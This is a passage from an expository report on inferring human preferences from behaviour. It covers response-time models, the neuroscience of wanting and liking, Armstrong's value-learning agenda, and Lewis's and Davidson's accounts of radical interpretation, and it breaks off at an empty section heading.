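The slow neighbour's preference is half as strong as the quick neighbour's, but she chooses just as consistently because she waits for more evidence. A helper with one slice of cake left might give it to the quick neighbour, although nothing in the record of their dinners would justify that choice.

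However, the comparison between neighbours depends on setting the noise to 1 for both. Doubling the drift, the bound and the size of the random fluctuations together doesn't change the choices or how long they take. The slow neighbour may therefore have the same drift as the quick one but noisier evidence and a higher bound.

There is good evidence that people decide faster when one option is clearly better. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites laboratory studies going back to 1931 and more recent evidence from outside the laboratory. Journal editors take longer over papers whose quality makes the decision close, and the time an eBay seller takes to answer an offer depends systematically on its perceived value. This pattern is odd if people budget their time sensibly, because they spend longest on close choices, which matter least. The usual explanation is that recognising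 a clear preference takes less time than discovering that one hardly has any.

### Learning preferences without assuming the shape of the noise

The formulas above assume a particular kind of noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) examines what an observer can learn about preferences without such an assumption, and finds that choices alone reveal nothing. Suppose that over 100 evenings a diner chooses fruit 60 times and cake 40 times. He could still prefer cake on average. If fruit was better by only 1 on each of the 60 evenings, and cake was better by 4 on each of the other 40, the total favours cake by 160 to 60, so cake is better by 1 on average.

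Response times can rule this out. If strong preferences produce quick choices, a diner with rare but intense cravings for cake should choose it quickly. The researchers' first theorem turns this into a test. Let x be the option the person chooses more often and y the other, and let F(t) be the share of choices of an option that the person has made by time t. The data reveal a preference for x if

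F_y(t) ≤ [P(x) / P(y)] · F_x(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by P(y) simplifies the test, which then requires the person to have chosen x at least as often as y before every deadline. If the diner has chosen fruit 20 times and cake 10 times within one second, fruit 45 times and cake 25 times within two, and fruit stays ahead at every other deadline, he prefers fruit on average. If he has chosen fruit 5 times and cake 30 times within one second, the test does not reveal a preference for either.

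The proof relies on people choosing faster when the difference in value is larger. Choices made within one second are therefore those in which the difference exceeded some amount, and a shorter deadline corresponds to a larger amount. If fruit leads at every deadline, then for every amount, fruit was better by more than that amount on at least as many evenings as cake was. The average difference therefore can't favour cake.

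The observer doesn't need to know how much faster people choose when their preference is stronger, only that response time decreases with strength of preference according to the same rule for both options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the noise averages to zero and that people choose whichever option has the higher value for them at that moment. They show that standard models with symmetric noise, and drift-diffusion models, always produce data that pass the test for the option the person really prefers. Extra randomness in the response times doesn't invalidate the test if it comes from an independent source.

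Symmetric noise means that the difference in value is as likely to be some amount above its average as the same amount below. Under this assumption, response times can also predict choices between options that the person has never compared. If the diner quickly chooses cake over melon but slowly chooses pudding over melon, he probably prefers cake to pudding. If he chooses cake over melon 80 per cent of the time, the right measure of his speed is the time by which he has made 62.5 per cent of those cake choices, rather than his average time. The advantage of cake exceeds its average on half of all evenings. These are also the evenings when he chooses cake fastest, and they make up 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 per cent of his cake choices.

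Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, report that this method correctly predicted 81 per cent of new choices in the original paper's data on snacks. On two sets of choices between gambles, it correctly predicted 76 and 72 per cent of new choices, while no standard method they tested exceeded 60 per cent on the first set or 59 per cent on the second. The advantage disappeared when they used a version with stronger assumptions about noise to predict how often people would choose each option.

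These are large improvements in predicting further choices. But Shah and colleagues' maze experiments showed that a program can predict behaviour well while getting the rewards badly wrong.

### Response times as feedback for machines

Recording response times can help programs that learn from people's comparisons. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product, so their choices show little about how much they dislike each one. With a = 1, a customer with a drift of 3 towards skipping skips 99.8 per cent of the time, and one with a drift of 6 skips more than 99.99 per cent of the time. It would take hundreds of offers to tell them apart by their choices alone, but the second customer decides in half the time, 0.17 seconds against 0.33.

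The paper's method divides the average choice by the average response time, as in the neighbours' example, and uses linear regression to relate the results to the features of each option. The researchers tested it with three real datasets of choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, simulated further answers from the fitted model, and had programs search for the participant's favourite option. Programs that used response times made fewer mistakes. But because the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, the results do not show how well the method works when real people depart from the model. The researchers also warn that response times may be unreliable in online work, where people's attention wanders.

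This method estimates v/a rather than v. That is enough to rank options for one person, because a is the same throughout, but it can mislead when used to compare people. The two neighbours have v/a values of 0.69 and 0.17, so the quick neighbour's preference looks four times as strong when it is only twice as strong.

Later work made the approach more suitable for training large models. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) started with rough estimates of the rewards and expected response times, then refined the rewards using a formula that small errors in those estimates barely affect. They proved that as true rewards grow, the error in learning from choices alone increases exponentially, while the error of their method increases only polynomially. Their experiments, which included a task with images, used synthetic and partly synthetic data.

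People also differ in how fast they read and how hard they find a task. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within similar groups, such as answers by the same person, and uses only their order. If someone takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 over another, the program learns that the first preference is stronger, but not by how much. In simulations, this method matched a choice-only program with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the times, so it came from the information in them. In their language-model experiments, they measured preference strength by how far annotators agreed instead of by response times.

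Echenique and colleagues address the problem that, when many people each give a single answer, the answer chosen most often may not be the one favoured by the average strength of preference. Suppose that 60 people prefer answer A with a drift of 1, 40 prefer B with a drift of 3, and the decision threshold a is 1 for everyone. A wins about 53 per cent of the comparisons, but the average drift favours B by 0.6. More data of the same kind would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer. Response times reveal the difference in strength of preference, because the people who prefer B decide in 0.33 seconds on average and those who prefer A in 0.76.

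The researchers proved that their method recovers the true average as the number of people grows, even if nobody answers twice and the observer doesn't know *a* in advance. In simulations, and on real data about choices between rewards at different times, it did as well as a method that was given the value of *a* from the start. The choice-only method's error levelled off. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly concludes that a program can't adapt to every possible new person from their choices alone, but can if it also receives their response times.

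The main proof assumes that everyone has the same bound. If bounds differ, the method can make cautious people look indifferent, although Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for this. Averaging also requires the normative assumption that equal drifts in two people represent equally strong wishes. If that is false, a brisk person might count for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much. The researchers note that the standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times, so nobody can apply these methods to them.

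### When a fast choice does not mean a strong preference

Benkert and colleagues develop a general theory of what response times can reveal, and warn that the speed of a choice reflects more than strength of preference. In an example by Amos Tversky, someone chooses between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. They take the dollar at once because that option is obviously better, if only slightly, but they might think for a long time about whether to go to Paris or Rome. An observer who used only speed would conclude that the dollar mattered more to them than the choice of city.

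People may also use different procedures for different decisions. Benkert and colleagues cite work by Ariel Rubinstein that distinguishes instinctive choices from contemplative ones. This makes it much harder to infer the diner's preferences. If he grabs the cake within a second, a helper using the drift-diffusion model would take his speed as evidence that he strongly prefers it, but a helper who assumes that very quick choices are impulses would draw the opposite conclusion from his speed.

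Benkert and colleagues' strongest evidence for using response times concerns nudges, such as default options that push people towards one choice. Someone who accepts a default only after a long hesitation was probably close to choosing the alternative. If two opposite defaults push an undecided person equally hard, an observer can use response times to work out how many people truly prefer each option. Benkert and colleagues tested this on an existing experiment that also included a neutral version without a nudge. Their prediction closely matched people's choices in the neutral version and was more accurate than those of other methods.

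So response times can help remove a distortion, at least when the observer knows what the distortion is and how people choose without it. For defaults, it is reasonable to treat the choice people make in the neutral version as their true preference, since few people care which box was already ticked. The neutral situation is harder to identify for the diner. He might choose fruit when the cake is covered and cake when he can see it, and an observer would have to decide which choice showed what he wanted.

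### Which way the drift points

Even perfect measurements of the diner's choices and response times would not determine his preference. In the drift-diffusion model, the drift gives the direction in which evidence tends to move. To infer what he wants, an observer must also assume that the evidence tends to move towards the option he prefers. The four readings of the diner from the start of the report, adapted so that he sometimes takes fruit, can all have a drift of 1 towards cake. The table assumes that a = 1.

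| Reading of the diner | How much he prefers cake | What else affects the drift | Drift | Cake chosen | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | Nothing | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Anti-rational | −1 | The planner reverses the sign | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Indifferent | 0 | Habit adds 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Impulsive | −0.5 | The sight of cake adds 1.5 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |

The full distribution of response times is also the same in every row, because the model's predictions depend only on the total drift and the bound. The deadline test has the same limitation. It assumes that people choose whichever option they value more at that moment, so for an anti-rational diner it would reliably identify the dish he likes less.

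Further experiments could still help the observer measure how the sight of cake affects the drift. If covering the cake changes the drift from 1 to −0.5, then seeing it adds 1.5, which is a more precise measure than counting slices would give. But the experiment doesn't show whether that sight tempts the person away from what he wants or reminds him how good the cake is, because the drift would change by 1.5 either way.

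### Wanting and liking in the brain

Neuroscientists often interpret the evidence in the drift-diffusion model as a difference in activity between neurons that compute the value of each option. Finding those neurons in the diner's brain might not be enough to read his preference, because research on reward suggests that the brain has more than one process that could count as valuing something.

Kent Berridge describes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* how he and his colleagues came to distinguish wanting a reward from liking it. Until the late 1980s, they assumed the two were the same. Most researchers also thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had proposed that dopamine signals become the experience of "yumminess". Berridge and his colleagues changed their minds after studying how rats responded to food. They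 judged liking from the animals' reactions to a taste, such as licking their lips, and found that it did not always match the animals' motivation to get the food.

The review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* summarises the main experiments. Rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet rewards, ate more and worked harder for food. Reducing or blocking dopamine had the opposite effect. In another experiment, animals that produced too much of one dopamine receptor became less willing to work for a reward, but their liking reactions stayed the same. Changing dopamine did not reliably change how much animals or humans liked the reward.

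An observer who measured the rats' pleasure by their eagerness would have wrongly concluded that raising dopamine made the sugar taste better to them. Response times can mislead an observer in the same way. If a cue such as the smell of cake increases the urge to take it, the diner may choose cake faster without enjoying it more.

People usually want what they like, but *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes addiction as the clearest exception. People may crave a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving them pleasure, even though they recognise the harm. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson propose that this happens because repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to drugs and related cues. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that they put "wanting" in quotation marks when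 they mean this kind of urge, because it need not involve a conscious goal. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts it with ordinary wanting, in which a person can state what they desire. The diner's plan to eat fruit would be ordinary wanting, the pull he feels when he sees the cake would be "wanting", and his pleasure in eating it would be liking.

Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, disagrees that motivation and pleasure need separate accounts. In his theory in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a single specification of a reward both makes an animal work for it and produces the emotion when the animal gets it. Rolls argues that this is efficient because genes then need to specify each goal only once. He calls the separation of wanting and liking "apparent", and treats the research on "wanting" as describing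 a learned tendency to approach rewards. If he is right, an observer would have a single reward to look for, but would still have to decide that the learned approach was not part of what the person wanted.

If Berridge is right, brain structure offers at least two candidates for the diner's preference, wanting and liking. Liking seems the better guide in some cases, but not all. If someone with an addiction craves a drug but no longer enjoys it, a helper has good reason not to supply it. If someone has lost motivation and makes no effort to get a dinner they would enjoy, most people would bring them a plate. But a novelist may spend years on a book that gives her little pleasure and still want to finish it more than anything else. Few of her friends would try to stop her, even if a brain scan showed that she enjoyed other things far more.

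## Relying on shared human judgement

The novelist's friends can decide that she should finish her book without a theory of dopamine, because they, like most people, think some things are worth doing even when they bring little pleasure. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong argues that all his normative assumptions draw on judgements of this kind. He admits that regret, stated values, emotions, narratives and the structure of an algorithm look like an ad hoc collection. But each gives an observer some access to how people judge what someone wants and how well that person is reasoning. The narrower assumptions therefore depend on a broad one, that these judgements are roughly right.

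### Model fragments

Armstrong uses "judgement" to mean the internal models people use to assess situations. Most people think, for example, that someone is less rational when drunk. People mostly use model fragments, such as the passing thought "he's being silly", and rarely consult a complete model of anyone. Armstrong lists several kinds of fragments.

| Kind of fragment | Armstrong's example | A similar thought about the diner |
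|---|---|---|
| A claim about reward | "I want chocolate now" | He wants something sweet |
| A claim about rationality | "I'm irrational around them" | He can't think straight near a cake |
| One action is better than another | Start a paper trail instead of relying on oral instructions | He should order before he sees the counter |
| An action is good or bad by some unstated standard | Compliment your lover often | He shouldn't eat so fast |
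| An outcome is good, bad or unlucky | The second prize is actually better | It's a pity the melon ran out |
| Something is surprising | "I didn't expect them to move to France" | I never thought he'd take the fruit |

Each fragment is partial evidence about a reward function, a planner or both. For example, a friend who thinks the diner should order before seeing the counter is assuming that the diner would rather eat fruit but will give in if he sees the cake. People also judge one person's situation from another's point of view, and think about what others think of them. Fragments can contradict one another, a problem Armstrong leaves for a later stage.

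Armstrong describes three ways to find the fragments. An observer can read the model inside the person's head directly. The observer can also watch for surprise and regret, which show that events differed from what the model predicted. He compares this to temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its predictions using the difference between what it expected and what it then observes. Finally, the observer can treat certain statements, made in certain circumstances, as roughly true reports of the model.

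Surprise, regret and statements are all part of a person's policy, so only direct access requires more than behaviour. But someone still has to define which behaviour counts as regret and which circumstances make people honest. Armstrong expects designers to do this by introspection. For example, they would trust a sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer more than an insecurely employed worker speaking on stage in front of the whole office. The information missing from behaviour then comes from the designers' own model fragments.

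### Combining the fragments

Armstrong built a research programme, *Research Agenda v0.9*, on this idea. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents the programme as a kind of IRL in which people supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inference.

The agenda starts from partial preferences, in which a person compares two situations that differ in only one respect, as in "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged". Each partial preference has a context, which is the mental model the person was using, and a weight, which is how strongly they feel about it.

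Few such thoughts are in anyone's mind at a given moment, so the observer has to ask questions. Because questions can create preferences as well as reveal them, Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals", which ask the person to imagine a small change to their present situation, without a long description that could sway them. For example, the observer may ask the diner what he would choose if the cake were stale, but not after telling him a ten-minute story about heart disease.

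The observer then groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations the person never considered. A fear of that alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Some ideas lose their clear meaning when extended, and the observer has to rely on what people associate with them. For example, someone who wants "natural" food usually has in mind food that is healthy, traditional and produced without pollution, and those ideas still apply in situations where "natural" no longer means much.

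The observer then sorts the preferences by level. Some concern the world, some concern the kind of person one is, and meta-preferences concern which preferences to have. The observer combines the meta-preferences first and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the lower-level preferences. Adding up the adjusted preferences gives a utility function, which scores whole states of the world, including their history. Armstrong chose this form because he expects it to stay stable when an AI modifies itself and it is easy to transfer between agents or situations.

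Suppose the diner prefers cake for its taste with a weight of 3 and fruit for his health with a weight of 2, so cake wins by 1. He also has a meta-preference that taste should matter less to him. If this halves the weight of taste to 1.5, fruit wins by 0.5. If it reduces the weight by less than a third, cake still wins. Armstrong doesn't let meta-preferences win automatically, and thinks a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person. Whether cake or fruit wins therefore depends on how the observer measures the strength of each preference and how much the observer lets a meta-preference change the weights of other preferences.

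### Objections to the agenda

One sympathetic critic of Armstrong's agenda compared it with early image recognition, where researchers designed features and reasoning steps by hand until much larger models with few hand-designed parts overtook their systems. The agenda is also built largely from parts people can understand, such as the levels of preference, and a large model might do the same work in a way nobody would have designed. The critic added that engineers learn how water and concrete behave before they design a dam, and that nobody yet knew enough about the basics of value learning to design a system for it.

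The critic also suspected that much of the difficulty is hidden in extracting the partial preferences. To work out what someone was comparing when they avoided the alley, a machine must already interpret people as having beliefs and aims. The critic trusted the meta-preferences even less, because people say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. In a strict mood, for example, the diner might sincerely say that pleasure should count for nothing. The agenda collects these opinions one at a time, without an overall model of the person that could show which to discount.

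The critic also objected to any model trained only to predict people, arguing that human values appear in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and that training for prediction pushes a model towards finer detail. Someone who wants to be healthy has no view about what each organ should be doing. With current medicine, a machine that protected their health and one that preserved their organs might act alike. If artificial organs became better than natural ones, the machine protecting health might offer them and the other would refuse.

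A reader replied that human brains also encode ideas differently, yet visitors to a foreign country can learn what people there value. The reader suggested having a machine find every reasonable way to extend what people have told it, invent cases where these extensions conflict, and ask people about those cases. The critic doubted that the answers would be worth much, because people contradict themselves when they face unfamiliar choices they have hardly thought about. The reader's method would find the right questions efficiently, but it would not solve this problem.

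### A few labels or a great many

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how much information people would have to supply. In the optimistic scenario, they supply a few labelled examples, called D: this case of anchoring is a bias, people are at least weakly rational, people often fail to think of options they have never encountered. The learner uses D to form rough categories of preference, belief and bias. With these categories it can use D′, a far larger collection that includes psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction, much as a short bilingual text would make it possible to read an encyclopaedia in Linear A.

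Without D, the learner would treat D′ as just more behaviour. It could explain every psychology paper as the work of a perfectly rational author who wanted to write those words, much as a listener may treat a dishonest politician's speech as a manoeuvre and ignore its content. Armstrong has suggested that, for a learner that already understood human concepts, D might be as short as a single instruction to take a given collection of psychology research as roughly true.

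People can learn a concept from labels without anyone defining it. In a commenter's example, a new factory worker hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping" and sees the colleague hit it. After enough repetitions, the worker knows that flooping usually goes with a certain noise, a loose belt or a slipped gear, though neither of them can classify every case. Aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, then "wants to be accepted", and eventually "wants". This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the colleague's remarks are labels that the worker could not have got from the machine's behaviour.

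In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many labels don't separate them. Armstrong points out that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. It is quite unlike racial bias, hindsight bias or the illusion of control, which also differ from one another. Some biases may therefore resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. The brain also reuses its parts, as when moral ideas about purity draw on disgust. In this scenario, a learner would get the labelled examples right but make large errors on cases the labels didn't cover. Correcting those errors would only slightly extend the range of cases it got right.

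Reading more would not necessarily help the learner. Armstrong cites a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how warfare has changed since. Answering these questions takes the understanding of preferences and biases that the learner was supposed to get from reading. Greater intelligence would not help either, because even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power will misclassify pictures if its labels are wrong or too few.

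People interpret one another easily, so a learner might copy whatever part of the brain does this, which Armstrong calls the Human Agency Interpreter. If a few examples are enough to isolate the interpreter, the learner gets the whole human theory of mind at once. In the pessimistic scenario, the interpreter is as entangled as everything else in the brain, so a few examples would not isolate it.

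*Human decision processes are not well factored*, from the AI company Conjecture, describes a small case of such entanglement. The writer shows an idea to a colleague, who asks whether there are better ways to do it, and the writer finds that fondness for the idea has become mixed with their view of the facts. But the writer thinks people can separate the two with some uncomfortable effort. If so, a learner could ask people to do part of the separating, at least for mistakes they can notice.

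Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the diner takes cake but approves of a machine that serves him fruit, his preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from a bias in acting or in approving. Martin expects approval to be less biased in some respects, such as impatience, but accepts that people would still have to label some biases. The comparison can't detect a bias that affects both actions and approval. For example, a buyer who offers $35 for wine after hearing the number 80 may also approve of paying $35.

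### An observer with the wrong starting point

*How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* describes a hypothetical case in which a capable learner could misunderstand humans and not correct the mistake. An alien notices that people speak differently in public and in private, and differently when emotional and when calm. Her own species is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. She finds plenty of evidence that seems to support this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but then obey them, which fits the praise better than the mockery.

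If someone calmly takes her aside to explain her mistake, she politely agrees but ignores the explanation, because her theory gives no weight to calm private remarks. If people switch to passionate public speeches on the subject, the speeches sound forced, and other people contradict them. Her predictions of human behaviour may still be excellent.

One reader of the essay proposed choosing a fact that people have a motive to lie about and checking whether they admit it more often in public or in private. As with Armstrong's lie detector, the alien would still have to assume that what holds for facts also holds for values. Another reader noted that developers have to give an AI some labelled examples of good and bad anyway, and that the AI could presumably learn from these which kind of speech to trust.

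A third reader disagreed that calm private speech is closer to what people value. In that reader's experience, excitement sometimes lets people say things they would otherwise hold back. Humans would have to agree on a correction before they could correct the alien.

### What language models inherit

Developers have since trained language models on large amounts of human writing, including the kinds of material Armstrong put in D′. Current models can explain what anchoring is and why people call it a bias. This is evidence against the most extreme version of the pessimistic scenario, in which a learner could read all of psychology without learning how people use words such as "want" and "mistake". The objection about levels of abstraction is also weaker here, because people write about wanting to be healthy far more often than about the state of each organ.

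But a model trained to predict text learns what people would write about the diner. Treating its answer as the truth about what he wants adds the normative assumption that people's written judgements are roughly right. Developers add more normative assumptions when they correct a model's obvious mistakes. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong describes a programmer who builds a clickbait detector by gathering examples and adjusting the program until its results look decent. The programmer is deciding which articles people click on without really wanting to read, even though the work feels like debugging.

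The hindsight experiments by Liang and colleagues offer some evidence that a model's judgements can substitute for people's. But the model only had to judge whether a purchase met a known want, which is easier than judging whether a purchase revealed a want or a mistake.

A harder test would give a model a few labelled cases of one bias, ask it about very different biases in situations unlike those in its training text, and compare its answers with those of people who had not seen the model's answers. The optimistic scenario would look more likely if accuracy stayed high, and the pessimistic one if every new kind of case needed its own labels. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong likewise says that how far human values can be extended to new circumstances is more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

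He describes a small experiment with pictures of faces, in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". If a program is rewarded for "happy" pictures, its rewards don't show whether the expression or the word matters. When it is then given smiling faces marked "sad", it should keep both interpretations as candidates. Unlabelled pictures are therefore useful because they show which features can occur separately and where to ask for a label, though not which feature people meant. A language model may have the same difficulty distinguishing what people want from what others usually write about people like them.

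### How far people agree

Armstrong explains everyday agreement by supposing that people have similar empathy modules, which estimate what others want, and prediction modules, which use those estimates to forecast behaviour. In *Is my result wrong*, he writes this as

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K),

where h_K is a record of K's behaviour in ordinary circumstances, ȟ_K is K's own inner record, and E_H is what H's module concludes. The formula makes two claims: two onlookers, H and J, reach similar conclusions about K, and K would reach much the same conclusion about themselves. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests that developers could give AI systems the built-in expectations that link behaviour to preferences in people.

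Onlookers from different cultures may not agree on why someone acted as they did. Macmillan's *Culture*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller asked people in the United States and southern India to explain everyday actions. Americans mostly referred to personal qualities, such as the type of person someone was. Indians more often referred to circumstances, such as unemployment or a lack of social power. Later research found similar differences between Americans and people in the Middle East, South Asia and East Asia.

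Miller counted the explanations that mentioned the person or the situation, and compared the groups by the share that mentioned the person. According to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, the gap between the countries was larger among adults than among children. This suggests that people partly learn how to explain behaviour as they grow up. Armstrong expects the modules to vary little because evolution reuses what it has already produced, but that can't be the whole explanation if learning also plays a part.

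Miller's participants were explaining actions and did not have to divide them into wants and mistakes, but how an observer explains an action can affect which preference they infer from it. An observer who looks to character might decide that the diner is greedy and infer that he likes cake. An observer who looks to circumstances might notice that his host baked the cake and that refusing it would be rude, and infer from the same slice that he wished not to offend.

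These cultural differences are limited. Choi and colleagues reviewed evidence that people explain behaviour by character in many cultures, including those of East Asia. East Asians differ in believing more strongly that context matters and in seeing character as easier to change. *Culture and cause* reports that American and Chinese students differed in how they explained social events but not physical ones. An AI could therefore find broad agreement that both character and circumstances matter, and still have to choose how much weight to give each.

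The same research found that English-language newspapers gave more weight to character when explaining crimes, while Chinese-language newspapers gave more weight to circumstances when explaining the same crimes. A language model trained mostly on English text could learn to favour explanations based on character without anyone having chosen this. Scholarship may not correct the imbalance, because the psychologist Lillard observed that accounts of how ordinary people understand minds draw mainly on European-American experience.

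Armstrong accepts that empathy modules differ somewhat between cultures and work well only in typical situations. By "typical" he means involving minds close to those that modern people know. He counts the Star Trek universe as more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slight variations on modern humans, while the Chinese of that time had very different ideas about hierarchy and good behaviour.

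Onlookers and the person they observe may also disagree, because people are partly blind to their own biases. The diner's friends may all think that he gives in to impulse, while he sincerely believes that he just likes cake. *Research Agenda v0.9* looks for his preferences in his own mental models, which may never include his friends' diagnosis. But he may also want to be free of bias, and know clearly what bias looks like in other people. An observer could then judge his dinners by the standard he applies to his friends. He might not accept the result. Armstrong expects people to answer "no", almost inevitably, when a machine tells them what they really prefer.

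## Is there a true preference to find?

If a machine tells a diner that he really prefers fruit and he disagrees, there are two ways to understand the disagreement. One is that there is a fact about what he prefers, and either he or the machine is wrong about it, as they could be about his height. Normative assumptions are then guesses that help an observer discover the preference. The other is that there is no such fact until someone chooses the rules for interpreting his behaviour, and he rejects the rules the machine applied. In that case, normative assumptions help to define the preference.

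### Definition or discovery

Armstrong takes the second view. In *Normative assumptions*, he argues that because nobody can deduce a normative assumption from observation, it is part of the procedure that defines a person's reward function, rather than a way of converging on a reward that already existed. The assumption therefore can't be correct or incorrect in itself, and people can only judge whether it defines the reward function well. His verdict on the rule that regret reveals reward is "kinda". He also thinks that human values are inconsistent and underdefined, so somebody has to choose how to resolve them, and that different people and cultures would choose very differently.

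Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Behaviour corresponds to "is", the reward function to "ought", and an assumption about the planner is the premise needed to get from one to the other.

The parallel with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is imperfect, because what someone wants seems to be a fact about them. A murderer wants his victim dead, but nobody infers from this that the victim ought to die. In that respect, inferring a preference from behaviour is more like inferring a disease from symptoms. Hume's gap fits better when an observer has to decide which of the diner's urges counts as what he really wants, because that judgment determines what a helper should serve.

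A reader of Armstrong's post objected that it assumes moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts exist independently of what people think. The reader thought a realist could explain the same points equally well. Armstrong's argument does need the further premise that a preference doesn't exist if behaviour cannot establish it. But many facts leave no proof behind. If the canteen has lost its early records, nobody can now show whether it baked an odd or even number of cakes in its first year, but it baked one or the other, and we can't decide which by definition.

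A realist can add that evidence often supports a claim without proving it. A fever, for example, makes it more likely that someone has malaria. The diner's regret, his hesitation and his morning request to the canteen could each make it more likely that he wants fruit. But doctors know how often malaria causes fever because they can test blood for malaria, and no comparable test shows whether the diner wants fruit. The realist therefore needs normative assumptions as much as Armstrong does, but treats them as hypotheses that may be false even if everyone accepts them.

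### Charity towards a stranger

Philosophers of language had argued about a similar problem for decades. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes W. V. O. Quine's example of a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

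His student Donald Davidson noticed that an interpreter has to work out both what a speaker believes and what her words mean. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". She may believe correctly that they are green and use "blue" to mean green, or she may use "blue" as we do and be wrong about emeralds. Both explanations fit what she says, just as a biased planner with a different reward function can produce the same behaviour. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) draws on decision theory, where beliefs and preferences are also both unknown. A man who bets on a horse may think that it will win or may just like the horse.

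Davidson's remedy was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. This is effectively a normative assumption. It still leaves some choices open, including the one about emeralds, but Davidson thought this harmless, just as being able to measure temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit doesn't make temperature unreal.

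The comparison with thermometers fits some of the ambiguity in preferences but not the worst of it. A room at 20°C is warmer than one at 10°C, and converting the temperatures to 68°F and 50°F doesn't change that. Similarly, multiplying all of the diner's rewards by ten doesn't change which dish he prefers. But the rational and anti-rational readings of the diner imply different preferences, as if one thermometer showed the first room as warmer and the other showed the second.

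### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave desires a larger part. He imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what sounds he makes, the state of every particle in him, and how all of this would change in other circumstances. Lewis then asked what Karl believes, desires and means. He wanted to know how, and how far, the physical facts settle the facts about Karl's mind, rather than how anyone could find out in practice.

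Lewis answered that Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever best fits our general theory of persons, which he thought must amount to "a mass of platitudes of common sense". He drew six constraints from this theory, and most have a counterpart among the normative assumptions.

| Lewis's constraint | What it requires | Closest normative assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our lights, allowing for his different evidence and upbringing | Shared human judgement |
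| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Near-rationality |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of one another | Trust in stated values |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to hide them | Trust in stated values, with allowance for lies |
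| Generativity | The rules that give his sentences their meanings are finite and preferably simple | Simplicity, applied to language only |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours | None |

Lewis's list omits felt regret and emotions, although people have many common-sense beliefs about both. He admitted that he might have overlooked important constraints. He deliberately excluded scientific findings that go beyond common sense, because he thought a definition based on them would no longer be a definition of desire as we ordinarily understand it. By that standard, a drift rate or a dopamine level could be evidence of what the diner wants, but not part of what wanting means.

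The constraints together rule out the degenerate readings of the diner. Rationalization excludes the anti-rational diner, but not the diner who wants exactly whatever he does, because his actions always suit his desires. The indifferent diner also satisfies even a strict reading of Rationalization, since all of his options tie for best. Charity excludes these two. Lewis's refined version requires that some set of basic values would produce roughly our desires if combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's if combined with his. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, but his desires can't be so strange that no such values exist.

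An obvious objection is that this judges Karl by our own opinions. Lewis replied by asking whether we should use opinions we don't hold. That is a fair answer to someone who wants a neutral standard, but it doesn't help two interpreters who hold different opinions.

Lewis's account shows that something can be fixed by definition and still have to be discovered. "The tallest person in the canteen" is a definition, but someone still has to measure the diners, and two may tie. Similarly, Lewis's constraints define what it is to have a desire, but the claim that nearly every human being has a system of beliefs and desires that fits those constraints is empirical. Armstrong could accept that the constraints define desire, but he is less hopeful than Lewis about how much the shared platitudes settle.

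### Whether the constraints leave one answer

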